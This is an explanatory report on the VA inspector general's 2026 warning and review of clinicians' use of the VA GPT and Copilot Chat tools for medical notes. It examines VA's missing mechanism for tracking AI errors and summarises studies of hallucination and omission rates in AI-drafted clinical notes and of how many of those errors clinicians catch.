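# The VA Inspector General's Warning on Generative AI in Veterans' Health Care

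## What the inspector general reported in January 2026

On 15 January 2026 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) warned of "a potential patient safety risk" in VA's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians could use two general-purpose AI chat programs to help with patient care and write medical notes, but the organisation that runs the hospitals had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of such programs. The warning was a two-page memorandum, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) (the January memorandum). The completed national review, the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) (the June report), followed almost five months later.

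### VA and its inspector general

VA provides health care, benefits and burials to veterans of the US armed forces. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the department employs about 450,000 people, has a budget of $441 billion for fiscal year 2026 and serves an estimated 18 million veterans. No other integrated health system in the country is as large as VA's medical arm, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA). VHA provides care at 1,380 facilities, including 170 medical centers, and has more than 9.1 million enrolled veterans, according to its *About VHA* page. In a system this large, even a rare error can recur many times before anyone connects the cases.

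The Office of Inspector General (OIG) independently inspects VA's programs under the Inspector General Act of 1978. A 1988 law also requires it to monitor the quality of VHA's medical care. The OIG has more than 900 staff and its own line in VA's budget, $296 million in fiscal year 2026. Its inspectors examine evidence and make recommendations to VA's leaders, and the inspector general must keep the Secretary of Veterans Affairs and Congress informed of serious problems. The OIG's findings do not define a standard of care or establish legal liability.

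The warning was about generative AI, which the OIG defined as AI that creates new content, such as text and images, from existing data in response to a user's prompt. For example, a clinician might give the program the transcript of a visit and prompt it to draft a note for the patient's file. The program writes new text, so the draft can differ from the transcript in ways the clinician has to notice.

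The form of the warning was also fairly new. The VA Office of Inspector General's *November 2025 Highlights* (2025), a monthly bulletin, announced that the office had begun to issue "preliminary result advisory memorandums" in place of its brief reports. The OIG uses them to share a critical finding widely before a review ends, so that VHA facilities can act on it. The bulletin's example of the older format was a report on insulin pumps that followed a suicide attempt by a patient at the Lexington VA Healthcare System, where several clinical staff had not recognised the patient's own pump as a lethal means. No such event led to the January memorandum. Inspector General Cheryl Mason said in an interview on The Federal Drive with Terry Gerton, *VA rolled out new AI tools quickly* (2026), that the work was part of the OIG's ordinary oversight and that no allegation or complaint had prompted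 it. Her office had been looking at AI in the department since late 2023.

Because the OIG published early, its report was less complete. The OIG said it followed the usual quality standards for federal inspections except the standard for reporting. It made no recommendations and promised a fuller analysis in the final report.

### The claims in the memorandum

VHA had authorised two chat tools for use with patients' health information: VA GPT, which VA created, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which VA provides to all its staff. The OIG noted that neither could search the web, so their knowledge was not current. VHA has since reported that Copilot Chat can search the web. The OIG cited VHA's guidance on the appropriate use of VA GPT in clinical settings as a draft, so clinicians already had the tool while that guidance was unfinished.

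The inspectors wrote that the tools' output can support medical decision-making and that clinicians can copy it into the electronic health record, which other clinicians later rely on. The memorandum contains no figures for how often either happens, and in June the VA Office of Inspector General reported that there was no way to measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work.

The OIG warned that generative AI can produce inaccurate output, including omissions, which may affect diagnosis and treatment. It cited an outside study, published in 2025 by Elham Asgari and colleagues, that found low but real error rates in AI summaries of medical text. The study did not examine VA clinicians at work. The OIG also quoted a July 2023 bulletin in which VA's own AI and technology offices wrote that generative AI "introduces new risks and unknown consequences" that could seriously harm veterans'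 privacy and safety.

A VHA directive makes the National Center for Patient Safety one of two offices with operational oversight of patient safety programs. The OIG concluded from its interviews that nobody had coordinated with the center when the chat tools went into clinical use. VHA's AI work in health care relied instead on what the OIG called "an informal collaboration" between the acting director of the National AI Institute, which is a three-person VHA team, and the Chief AI Officer in VA's Office of Information and Technology.

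The VA Office of Inspector General's central finding was that VHA had no "formal mechanism to identify, track, or resolve risks associated with generative AI". If a physician notices that a chat tool has dropped a drug allergy from a summary, the physician can correct that note. But without a common process, nobody collects the observation, compares it with others like it or changes the prompt that led to it. The OIG wrote that VHA lacked "a feedback loop" and "a means to detect patterns". Mason told WMAR-2 News in *As VA expands AI in health care, OIG raises concerns* that there were no real protocols, and that each medical professional was "kind of on their own" in deciding how and where to report a problem.

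This claim has the strongest support of all. The OIG learned that VHA had no such mechanism from leaders of the National AI Institute, the Office of Information and Technology and the National Center for Patient Safety, who would have known if one existed. VA did not dispute the claim in its public replies.

### How the inspectors worked, and what they did not examine

The OIG opened the review on 14 October 2025. (The summary page for the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* lists 16 October, but the memorandum and the June report both list 14 October.) Six days later the team stopped work because of the federal government shutdown, and it resumed on 13 November. It held the last interview for the memorandum on 10 December, so the finding came from about five weeks of active work. The OIG sent VHA a draft on 5 January 2026, dated the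 final text 7 January and published it on 15 January. It addressed the memorandum to the Under Secretary for Health, who heads VHA, and sent copies to the veterans' affairs committees of both houses of Congress, among others.

For the review as a whole, the inspectors read VA and federal policies, internal documents and messages, and meeting minutes, and they interviewed leaders in VHA and the Office of Information and Technology. Interviews and documents are a sensible way to find out whether a process exists, but they are poorly suited to finding out what happens in an examination room. Mason conceded on The Federal Drive with Terry Gerton that it was "a little tricky" to say how clinicians used the tools, because "they all use it differently".

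The memorandum contains no case of a harmed patient, but this is limited reassurance because VHA had no formal way of collecting such cases. The inspectors also reported no tests of the chat tools, such as running them on sample records and counting the mistakes. They established a weakness in VHA's controls, but not how accurate VA GPT and Copilot Chat were.

The OIG also did not tell VHA to withdraw, suspend or restrict the tools. Its stated purpose was to make VHA's leaders "aware of this risk to patient safety".

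### First reactions

VA responded on the day of publication. Nextgov/FCW's *VHA lacks ‘formal mechanism’ for mitigating clinical AI chatbot risks, watchdog says* (2026) reports a statement from VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz that "VA clinicians only use AI as a support tool" and that the appropriate VA staff always make the decisions about care. The OIG had also described AI output as supporting decisions, and its concern was that faulty output might mislead the person deciding. The statement may well be true, but it did not address that concern or whether VHA could detect such faults across its hospitals.

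WMAR-2 News asked the VA Maryland Health Care System what safeguards kept inaccurate AI text from affecting treatment and received the same statement. When the station asked whether clinicians had to verify AI-generated content independently before using it, VA referred it back to that answer. VA's guidance on generative AI does make staff responsible for reviewing the output for accuracy, as Military.com reported in *VA's AI Tools Lack Patient Safety Oversight, Watchdog Warns*. VA spokespersons later stressed to the press that physicians should proofread what the chat tools write.

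Proofreading is a safeguard, but it protects only the note being read, and it depends on a busy reader spotting a plausible mistake. U.S. Medicine, a publication that covers federal health care, contrasted VA's reply with a Stanford University report that found clinicians' diagnoses were markedly less accurate after they saw flawed AI recommendations.

*VA watchdog issues warning on AI use by medical staff* (Nieberg, 2026), an article on the military news site Task & Purpose, includes the views of three people outside the department. The memorandum contains no recommendations, but Matthew Miller, formerly the executive director of VA's suicide prevention program, took it as an official recommendation of "a 'stopping of the presses'" for the two tools. Mason indirectly rejected that reading in February. When the host of The Federal Drive with Terry Gerton suggested that the memorandum was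 a flashing yellow light and not a stop sign, Mason replied, "That's exactly what it is." There is more support for Miller's other claim that, from what the OIG had found, appropriate safeguards might not be in place.

In that interview, Mason went beyond the January memorandum by saying that VA should put the chat tools in a higher risk category, which would bring closer tracking. She called this a suggestion and qualified it with "if appropriate". The memorandum does not discuss risk categories, which the OIG took up in June.

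David Shulkin, who was Secretary of Veterans Affairs in 2017 and 2018 and now consults on technology for health care companies, told Nieberg that the memorandum was not an argument for VA "to stop or slow down". He called it appropriate and said more work remained to make sure staff used the technology properly. He was right that the memorandum did not argue for stopping, but the OIG had not written whether VA should slow down, although Mason told WMAR-2 News that her office did not aim to slow innovation. VHA could set up a way to report AI errors without taking the tools from anyone, but testing each clinical use before staff adopt it might well slow adoption.

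James McCormick, executive director of government affairs at Vietnam Veterans of America, a membership organisation, told Nieberg that the group had received no complaints about AI at VA and would support a deeper look if problems had come up. This does not conflict with the memorandum, which did not rest on complaints. The lack of complaints is weak evidence that the tools are safe, because veterans can complain about an AI error only if they know that a chat tool helped to write the note, and VA had no way to identify such notes afterwards.

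### The completed review

The inspectors continued working after publishing the warning. They held their last interview on 2 February 2026 and finished analysing the evidence on 5 February. The Under Secretary for Health, John Bartrum, sent VHA's comments on the draft on 19 May, and the OIG published the June report on 11 June. If the OIG had followed its usual process, the public would not have learned of the gap until then.

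The June report confirmed the January finding and widened the inquiry. The VA Office of Inspector General examined what staff used the chat tools for, how VA had classified the tools under federal AI rules, and whether the existing system for reporting medical errors could record mistakes made by an AI program. It made three recommendations and described VA's first steps in response to the memorandum. It again reported no cases of patient harm and no tests of the tools' accuracy.

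The inspectors themselves used one of the two tools, Copilot Chat, to go through interview transcripts and other documents for the June report. They used standardised prompts that colleagues had reviewed and evaluated beforehand, and checked the output against the source material.

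## The two chat tools and how clinicians use them

VA gives its staff access to several chat tools, but the VA Office of Inspector General focused on the two cleared for patient information, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Both run on large language models, AI systems that learn patterns from huge amounts of text and also power ChatGPT.

### VA GPT and Copilot Chat

VA began piloting its own chat tool in 2024. In early 2025 Charles Worthington, then VA's chief AI officer, told MeriTalk, a publication about government technology, that the pilot had just grown from about 1,000 users to about 4,000. Nihill reported that a VA official named Yuen said at a conference that the early version was "not quite as featureful as we would like", but that VA "went forward and let people play with it anyway". By September 2025 the pilot had become a general service. *Advancing VA Care Through Artificial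 Intelligence* (2025), the transcript of a House Committee on Veterans' Affairs hearing that month, records Worthington's testimony that all VA employees had access to a secure generative AI tool.

VA developed VA GPT with Microsoft, according to FedScoop's June 2026 article *VA seeks information on new AI interface and API for workforce*. The OIG did not report which language model either tool uses. Worthington testified that VA typically gets its language models through the big cloud companies, which run them in an area set aside for VA and must attest that the area meets VA's security requirements. This protects the privacy of a medical history that a clinician pastes in, but does not affect whether the program summarises the history correctly.

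VA's librarians teach staff to use the tools, and their October 2025 slides, the VA Library Network's *Intro to genAI and Prompt Engineering Demo* (2025), list what each tool could do at the time. VA GPT's data ended in October 2023. In September 2025, VA added the ability to upload up to 20 PDF files at a time. Copilot Chat, the basic version of Microsoft's assistant, became available to all VA employees in July 2025, and VA added a link to it in Outlook two months later. Users could upload three files a day. VA had not yet rolled out the full version, which works inside Word and Excel, across the department.

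Neither tool could search the web during the OIG's review, which matters more for some tasks than others. Summarizing a patient's file takes little recent knowledge because the facts are in the file. But if a clinician asks which drug is now the first choice for a condition, the answer depends on what the model learned in training. In January 2026, VA GPT's data was more than two years old, so it could miss a new drug or a revised guideline unless the clinician pasted in the newer text.

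Clinicians could also look for current evidence with two outside services, Perplexity and OpenEvidence, which the librarians' slides list as "allowed" but not "approved" by VA. Perplexity is a search chatbot, and OpenEvidence answers medical questions with links to published research. The slides say staff must never enter veterans' data into unapproved services.

### How a clinician makes a note

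The OIG calls the process document-grounded generation, a term from a 2021 computer science paper by Shrimai Prabhumoye and colleagues. It means that the program writes new text on the basis of a document that the user supplies. For a medical note, the steps are:

1. The clinician pastes patient information into the chat tool, such as the transcript of a visit or a set of older notes.
2. The clinician adds a prompt that describes the text to write, for example a progress note under certain headings.
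3. The program produces a draft.
4. The clinician compares the draft with the source and corrects it, as VA's guidance requires.
5. The clinician copies the result into the electronic health record.

In an invented example, a physician sees a 67-year-old man with diabetes and high blood pressure. He says he takes metformin for his diabetes but stopped lisinopril, his blood pressure drug, two weeks ago because it made him cough. The physician pastes the transcript of the visit into VA GPT and asks for a progress note with a list of medications. The draft lists metformin and lisinopril. Both drugs are in the transcript and the note reads well, but the list is wrong because he no longer takes lisinopril. The physician notices the mistake, records that he stopped the drug and why, and copies the note into his file. If she had missed it, the next clinician might have concluded that lisinopril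 was not working and added a second drug.

The physician might have prevented the mistake by asking for two lists, one of the drugs the patient takes now and one of the drugs he has stopped, with reasons. The OIG noted that output "can vary significantly based on the quality of the prompt", so the wording of a prompt can affect patient safety.

VA helped clinicians write prompts but did not control what they wrote. The National AI Institute and the Chief AI Officer team offered tip sheets, regular online presentations and instructions for clinical documentation with VA GPT. They also hosted libraries of staff-written prompts, which VA did not select or evaluate. The tips were suggestions, so two physicians in the same clinic could use different prompts for the same kind of note. One VA AI leader told the inspectors that the two tools "are not purpose-built as clinical solutions". VA was still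 teaching clinicians to write notes with them while it piloted a separate tool, Ambient AI Scribe, for clinical documentation.

### What clinicians use the tools for

The best evidence of clinical use comes from an application that two VHA employees created to let colleagues share prompts for VA GPT and Copilot Chat. The OIG found 135 prompts in it and classified 79 (59%) as clinical. Of those 79, 56 were for writing clinical notes, 17 for summaries and 6 for other purposes.

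These prompts show that some VA staff wanted to use the chat tools for patient care, and what kinds of task they had in mind. They cannot show how common clinical use is. Staff chose whether to upload a prompt, and those who did are probably more enthusiastic about AI than their colleagues. The number of prompts also does not measure how often they are used, since one prompt for a discharge note might serve hundreds of clinicians every day while another might have been used only once, by its author. And 135 prompts is a small number compared with the tens of thousands of people who have signed up for VA GPT.

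The sample could also contain few prompts about diagnosis or treatment even if clinicians often ask such questions. Prompts for notes are worth sharing because clinicians write the same kinds of note repeatedly. A physician who asks a quick question about a puzzling set of symptoms has little reason to save the prompt, let alone upload it to the application.

Nieberg wrote in January that doctors were not using AI to diagnose patients. The OIG's evidence does not show whether this is true, because VA had no way to measure clinical use and the inspectors did not report what the other six prompts were for.

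At the September 2025 hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Tom Barrett, asked whether a practitioner could describe a veteran's conditions to a language model and ask which risk factors to look for. Evan Carey, the acting director of the National AI Institute, replied that VA had tools where providers "can get general advice", including on recommended procedures and guidelines. Carey did not name the tools or estimate how many providers used them this way.

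VA has described the purpose of its chat tools in different ways. Its public inventory of AI uses for 2025, as MeriTalk summarised it in February 2026, described VA GPT as a chat interface to help employees with administrative tasks. The librarians' training sessions used examples of this kind, such as drafting a performance review, planning a project and finding broken links on internal websites. But in May 2026 VA asked companies for information about a new AI interface for its workforce, and one of its example users was an oncology clinician who might look up drug interactions, summarise a patient's history and write take-home materials for the patient. FedScoop also reported that VA was piloting tools from several leading AI companies, so VA GPT and Copilot Chat may not remain the main tools for long.

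### How many people use them

The available user numbers measure different things, and the largest are for people who have received access to VA GPT. VA's AI strategy, *Building the Future*, which was online by October 2025, reports more than 100,000 employees "onboarded". Later figures are slightly lower, at over 95,000 in the 2025 inventory and 95,000 sign-ups in May 2026, and VA has not explained the difference. Each of these figures is more than a fifth of VA's staff, but includes people who tried the program once and never returned.

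The number of daily users is a better guide to regular use. FedScoop reported just over 5,500 daily users of VA GPT in late May 2026, about 6% of those who had signed up. The figure covers all of VA, including staff who process benefit claims or manage contracts, and excludes Copilot Chat. VA can evidently count VA GPT's users, but it cannot tell from that count how many of them are writing about patients.

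The OIG also counted active users on two discussion sites on Microsoft Teams, VA's workplace messaging system. Over the 90 days from 9 October 2025 to 6 January 2026, the Chief AI Officer team's site for feedback on VA GPT had 10,997 active users and the National AI Institute's general AI site had 4,835. The OIG used these numbers as a sign of the tools' popularity. The larger site had only 1,303 posts and replies in that time, so more than seven in eight of its active users must have read without posting.

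Some press coverage treated these visitors as users of the chat tools. HIPAA Journal, a publication about health privacy, reported that the OIG had found "more than 15,000 VA staff members" using the two tools. This appears to be the sum of the visitors to the two discussion sites, 15,832, which double-counts anyone who visited both. TechTarget wrote that thousands of VHA staff had "actively engaged" with the tools. That is very likely true, given the daily figures for VA GPT, but the Teams numbers don't establish it. They may include people who only read about the tools, and they omit clinicians who use the tools without visiting either site.

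### The benefits VA reports

VA's AI strategy gives three main figures in favour of VA GPT: users save an average of two to three hours a week, 70% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed that the tool improved their overall job satisfaction, and the pilot cost $1.25 per user a month. The strategy also gives the time saving as about 10 hours a month, which is roughly the same.

The time and satisfaction figures come from users' own answers. The strategy attributes the hours to "user feedback", and Worthington told Congress that users had reported savings of over two hours a week "in surveys". People can misjudge how long a task would have taken without help, and those who like a tool may be more willing to answer questions about it. The strategy does not give the number of respondents or explain whether they subtracted time spent checking the output. By February 2026, the inventory described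 the 70% of respondents as "more than 70% of users", which is a stronger claim unless the respondents were typical.

The figures also cover VA employees in general, so they do not measure how much time physicians or nurses save. At the hearing, Barrett gave the same figure of two to three hours a week for "ambient scribes". These tools listen to a visit and draft the note, and are a different product from VA GPT.

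Because the tool's price is so low, the case for it depends less on exactly how many hours it saves. At $1.25 for 10 hours, VA pays about 12 cents for each hour saved. If users overestimated their savings tenfold, each hour would still cost only $1.25, far less than an hour of any employee's time. But the strategy does not itemize the $1.25, and the calculation leaves out the cost of any mistakes that reach a patient's record. Mistakes in a meeting agenda cost almost nothing, but nobody has estimated the cost of mistakes in clinical notes, because VA has not measured how often its clinicians' AI drafts contain errors or how many of those errors remain after proofreading.

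*VA Moves AI Beyond Pilots to Improve Veteran Care*, a later GovCIO Media report on a conference talk by VA's acting chief AI officer, Kimberly McManus, gives a larger figure of "up to six hours per week" saved by some employees who used general-purpose AI tools. This is the top of a range, so it does not mean that the average has doubled, and the article does not explain how the savings were measured.

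VA has stronger evidence for some of its other AI tools. A VA study comparing colonoscopies with and without an AI device found that the device raised the odds of detecting an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, by 21%. VA has cited no comparable study of its chat tools. It could run one by measuring how long clinicians take to finish their notes with and without a chat tool, including time spent correcting drafts, and by having reviewers count the errors left in both sets.

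## How errors enter AI-written medical notes, and how often

The OIG had no error rates from VA, so it relied on a British study of a different system. Since then, researchers have tested newer systems and examined how well clinicians proofread AI text. None of these studies tested VA's chat tools, but they give a rough idea of how often drafts contain errors and how many a busy reader will miss.

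### Hallucinations and omissions

A hallucination is output that an AI system presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by the source. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a consultation about chest pain in which the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but an AI scribe noted a definite allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin for a suspected heart attack, so a clinician who trusted that note might withhold a drug the patient needed.

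An omission is relevant information in the source that the AI's output leaves out. In another consultation from the same study, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note contained a new prescription and no allergy information. The next prescriber might assume that the patient has no allergies.

Language models write by choosing likely words, and they can fill a gap in the source with one. When one patient's name was inaudible, an AI scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Other errors start from something a person said. A clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately took it back, but two scribes recorded the splint as applied. Scribes also recorded an ECG as already performed when the clinic still had to arrange it.

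Such a mistake can affect care long after the visit. Sorin and Klang (2026) point out in *AI Scribe Safety* that people copy, summarise and code signed notes, and that other AI tools use them as source material. If a VA clinician pastes a note with the false aspirin allergy into a chat tool, the new summary will probably repeat it, and comparing the summary with the note won't reveal the error. The allergy then appears twice in the file and looks better established.

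A summary can also introduce an error when the record is correct. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave mostly positive feedback on AI summaries of patients' charts, but one summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "severe" when it was recorded as "moderate". Severity helps doctors decide whether to replace the valve, so this error could make an operation more likely.

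### The study behind the OIG's figures

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments, each using 25 consultation transcripts. Nearly all the transcripts came from a public collection of mock primary care visits between real clinicians and actors. GPT-4-32k-0613, a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, generated 450 notes containing 12,999 sentences from transcripts containing 49,590 sentences.

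The team recruited 50 doctors, and two of them checked each note. The doctors marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant and missing from the note. They called an error "major" if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or management. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

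In the study, 191 note sentences (1.47%) contained hallucinations, of which 84 (44%) were major. The notes also omitted 1,712 transcript sentences (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major. The VA Office of Inspector General rounded these figures to 1.5%, 44%, 3.5% and 17% in the June report. "Major" is a judgement about what an error could do. The study could not measure harm because the patients were actors.

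Of the hallucinations, 43% were fabrications and 30% were negations, in which the note denied a clinically relevant fact. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note with instructions for treatment and follow-up. Asgari and colleagues concluded that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of individual errors, because a larger share of the hallucinations were major. But the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a clinician who looks only for invented facts will miss most of the serious errors.

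The rates are averages over good and bad prompts. Four of the experiments, each with 25 notes, show how much the instructions mattered:

| Instructions to the model | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt with a template (Experiment 3) | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Revised prompt with stricter style rules (Experiment 8) | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| Extract a list of facts first, then write the note (Experiment 5) | 25 | 47 | 188 |
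| Fixed output format, after several revisions (Experiment 11) | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The rules in Experiment 8 required notes to record whether the patient had drug allergies and every important negative finding, such as the absence of a fever. The fixed format also improved with revision. Its first version, Experiment 6, had 61 major omissions. The differences between 24 and 10 major omissions, and between 4 and 25 major hallucinations, are hard to dismiss as chance. The drop from 4 to 1 is weaker evidence. The researchers revised and scored their prompts on the same kind of short consultation, so the best prompts might do worse on other material.

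Asgari and colleagues wrote that their best results beat published error rates for human note-takers. But in their own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI notes and fewer omissions.

All the authors worked for TORTUS, a company that sells an AI scribe, when they wrote the paper or, in one case, revised it. The first two experiments used prompts from the company's product. The paper discloses the employment but declares no competing interests, and TORTUS uses the study to promote its safety work on a web page titled *CREOLA*. Nieberg noted the connection in January, but the June report does not mention it. The authors had a commercial reason to show that careful prompting makes AI notes safe. This conflict of interest gives some reason to doubt the claim that AI outperforms humans, but little reason to doubt the OIG's warning, since the authors also published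 their worst results and the OIG used the study to argue for more caution.

### From sentences to notes

A rate of 1.5% sounds small, but it applies to sentences, and a note has many of them. Multiplying 1.5% by 44% gives 0.66%, or about one major hallucination in every 150 sentences. The chance that a given sentence has none is therefore 99.34%. If errors are independent, the chance that a 40-sentence note has at least one is

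1 − 0.9934⁴⁰ ≈ 0.23,

or about 23%. The notes in the study were shorter, at 29 sentences on average, for which the same calculation gives about 17%.

Errors probably cluster, because a poor prompt or a confusing conversation can cause several in the same note. Experiment 5 produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations from fewer than 6% of the notes, while with the prompt from Experiment 8, at most one note in 25 contained a major hallucination. Clustering puts the same number of errors in fewer notes, so the 23% estimate for the share of notes affected is probably too high. Fox and colleagues found a similar pattern in their audit of 565 notes, which contained roughly 265 distinct errors. If those errors had been scattered at random, about 37% of the notes would have had at least one, but 31% did.

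The clustering of errors does little to protect a clinician who uses a bad prompt. In Experiment 5, the model averaged one major hallucination per note, so a clinician who saved and reused that prompt would have kept getting major hallucinations.

The 3.5% omission rate is a share of transcript sentences, while the 1.5% hallucination rate is a share of note sentences, so adding them to get a total error rate of 5% would be meaningless. The average consultation had 110 transcript sentences, and the average note lacked 0.64 pieces of information that the doctors considered major, compared with 0.19 major hallucinations. Nieberg's article described errors in "somewhere between 1% and 3% of cases", but these rates are shares of sentences, and the share of patients whose notes contain an error is likely to be higher.

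### Why these rates do not apply directly to VA

VA GPT and Copilot Chat are different software from the system in the study, and may use newer models that make fewer mistakes than a 2023 version of GPT-4. But a VA clinician may paste in years of notes about a patient with many illnesses, which gives the program more to confuse or leave out than the study's short mock consultations did. The doctors in the study also checked unedited drafts, whereas VA clinicians are supposed to correct theirs.

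The biggest difference may be in the prompts. The researchers wrote a small number, counted the errors each produced and discarded the ones that did badly. VA's clinicians write their own prompts or borrow a colleague's, and nobody counts the errors. In Experiment 5, asking the model to extract the facts before writing increased major hallucinations sixfold. A conscientious VA physician could easily try the same thing, because it seems careful, and would have no way to learn of that result.

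These differences have opposing effects, so VA's true error rate could be higher or lower than the study's. The study's experiments directly support the OIG's argument that an organised approach to refining and testing prompts could reduce errors, so the study is better evidence for that argument than for VA's error rate.

### Error rates in newer systems

The 1.47% hallucination rate that the OIG cited is at the bottom of the published range. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for researchers who study AI summaries of medical text, puts reported rates at 1.47% to 61.6%. Much of this spread may come from how researchers choose their material and count errors.

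In an August 2026 audit, Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations, none with a real patient, through three commercial scribes. AI models flagged thousands of possible errors in the resulting 565 notes, and two models then tried to refute each of the more important ones. After this check, 31.3% of notes still had at least one error. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medications, including a painkiller dose that a scribe had halved. Access to patient records, which the scribes lacked, might have prevented some mistakes, but 24.8% of notes still had an error when invented identities and dates were excluded.

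They then reviewed 115 of the notes again under a different instruction. The strict reviewers, which had to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to, found errors in 27.8% of these notes. When the same model kept anything that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct, the share rose to 96.5%. "One note in three" is therefore a count of fairly clear errors. AI models did most of the reviewing, and Fox's contact address is at Composo, an AI evaluation company. But a physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and a clinician with no part in the study upheld 12 of 12.

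Evidence from real patients is similar. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) asked physicians at the University of California, Davis, to rate AI-drafted notes from their own visits in mid-2024. Of 356 drafts, 18% had omissions and 11.5% had hallucinations. In 5.3%, the physicians found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain or a false statement that the patient had diabetes. Physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rates may be higher.

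VHA researchers have also found that AI notes are worse than clinicians' notes. They gave recordings of five standardised visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, according to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, preferred the human notes in every case. The gap was as large as 23 points on a 50-point scale, as epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports. The Hospitalist adds that the scribes had particular trouble with background noise and masks. A chat tool does not listen to the visit, but it would repeat such mistakes if given a faulty transcript.

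There is less evidence on general-purpose chat programs, which are closer to VA's tools. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* reports assessors' ratings of documents that two 2025 models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrote for one physician to send to another. For most qualities, more than 90% of Claude's ratings were favourable, but neither model exceeded 90% for accuracy.

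Summaries of hospital stays seem especially prone to omissions. In *OmitEHR* (2026), a paper on software that searches for missing information, two clinicians checked possible omissions in 25 AI-written summaries and agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 AI discharge summaries at a Dutch hospital with physicians' versions for the same patients. The AI versions were less complete but about as correct, and more concise. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI summaries and 95.5% of the physicians'.

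AI notes should be compared with clinicians' notes, which also contain errors. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every one. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters found 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. In a small trial, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, AI notes scored slightly higher on average than clinicians' notes for quality but slightly lower for accuracy, across 18 pairs.

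The evidence therefore shows that serious errors were still common enough in 2026 for a health system to need a way to catch them, but not that AI notes are always worse than human ones. It is harder to tell how much newer models have improved, because the older and newer studies counted errors differently.

### How many errors clinicians catch

VA relies on its clinicians to check AI output, and its leaders emphasised users' responsibility in interviews with the OIG. Whether this review is enough depends on how many errors clinicians miss.

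Human review removes some errors. Clinicians often correct names, drug doses and details of tests in AI drafts, according to *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians deleted it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in health care, cites the most favourable figure, a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after human review. But those notes came from speech recognition, which tends to produce errors that look odd on the page, while a language model's errors usually read as smoothly as the rest of the note.

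In the most direct test of whether physicians catch AI errors, Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reported that 13 to 15 participants failed to deal adequately with the errors, and that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. All but one sent at least one reply with an error, Medical Economics reported. This was a small simulation that used messages instead of notes, and physicians might take more care with a real patient they had just seen. Still, they missed roughly two thirds to three quarters of the errors, which is a poor result if physician review is the only safeguard.

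*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) reports an automated count of errors in 1,570 real drafts of messages to patients. The drafts that clinicians used averaged 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 for those they discarded, so clinicians were evidently good at avoiding bad drafts. But some subtle errors, such as failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, were slightly more common in the drafts they used.

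Clinicians also do not check everything. At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 AI notes unedited. Many of those notes may have needed no changes, since physicians reported no problems in about two thirds of the drafts they rated. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, where 56 respondents used general-purpose AI, mostly ChatGPT, for documentation at least weekly. By their own estimates, they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line. Nearly two thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient if it had entered the record. Those who trusted the tools more tended to check less, which is worrying if trust grows as the tools improve.

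Experience only partly protects clinicians against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, many followed it even though they could see the image themselves. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers.

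The share of errors that clinicians catch matters in a system as large as VHA. Suppose that 5.3% of drafts contain a potentially serious error, as at Davis, or 5,300 of every 100,000. If clinicians catch 90% of these, 530 notes enter the record with such an error. If they catch only 30%, as in the experiment with planted errors, 3,710 do. VA's own rates are unknown, and most of these errors might never affect a patient. But even very good proofreading would leave hundreds of notes to correct, so review is necessary but not sufficient.

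Review is probably least effective for summaries. A physician who has just seen a patient can check a draft note against memory, but one who asks for a summary of a long file often does so to avoid reading it, and can't spot what is missing without reading the file. Some of the clinical prompts that VA staff shared were for summarizing files.

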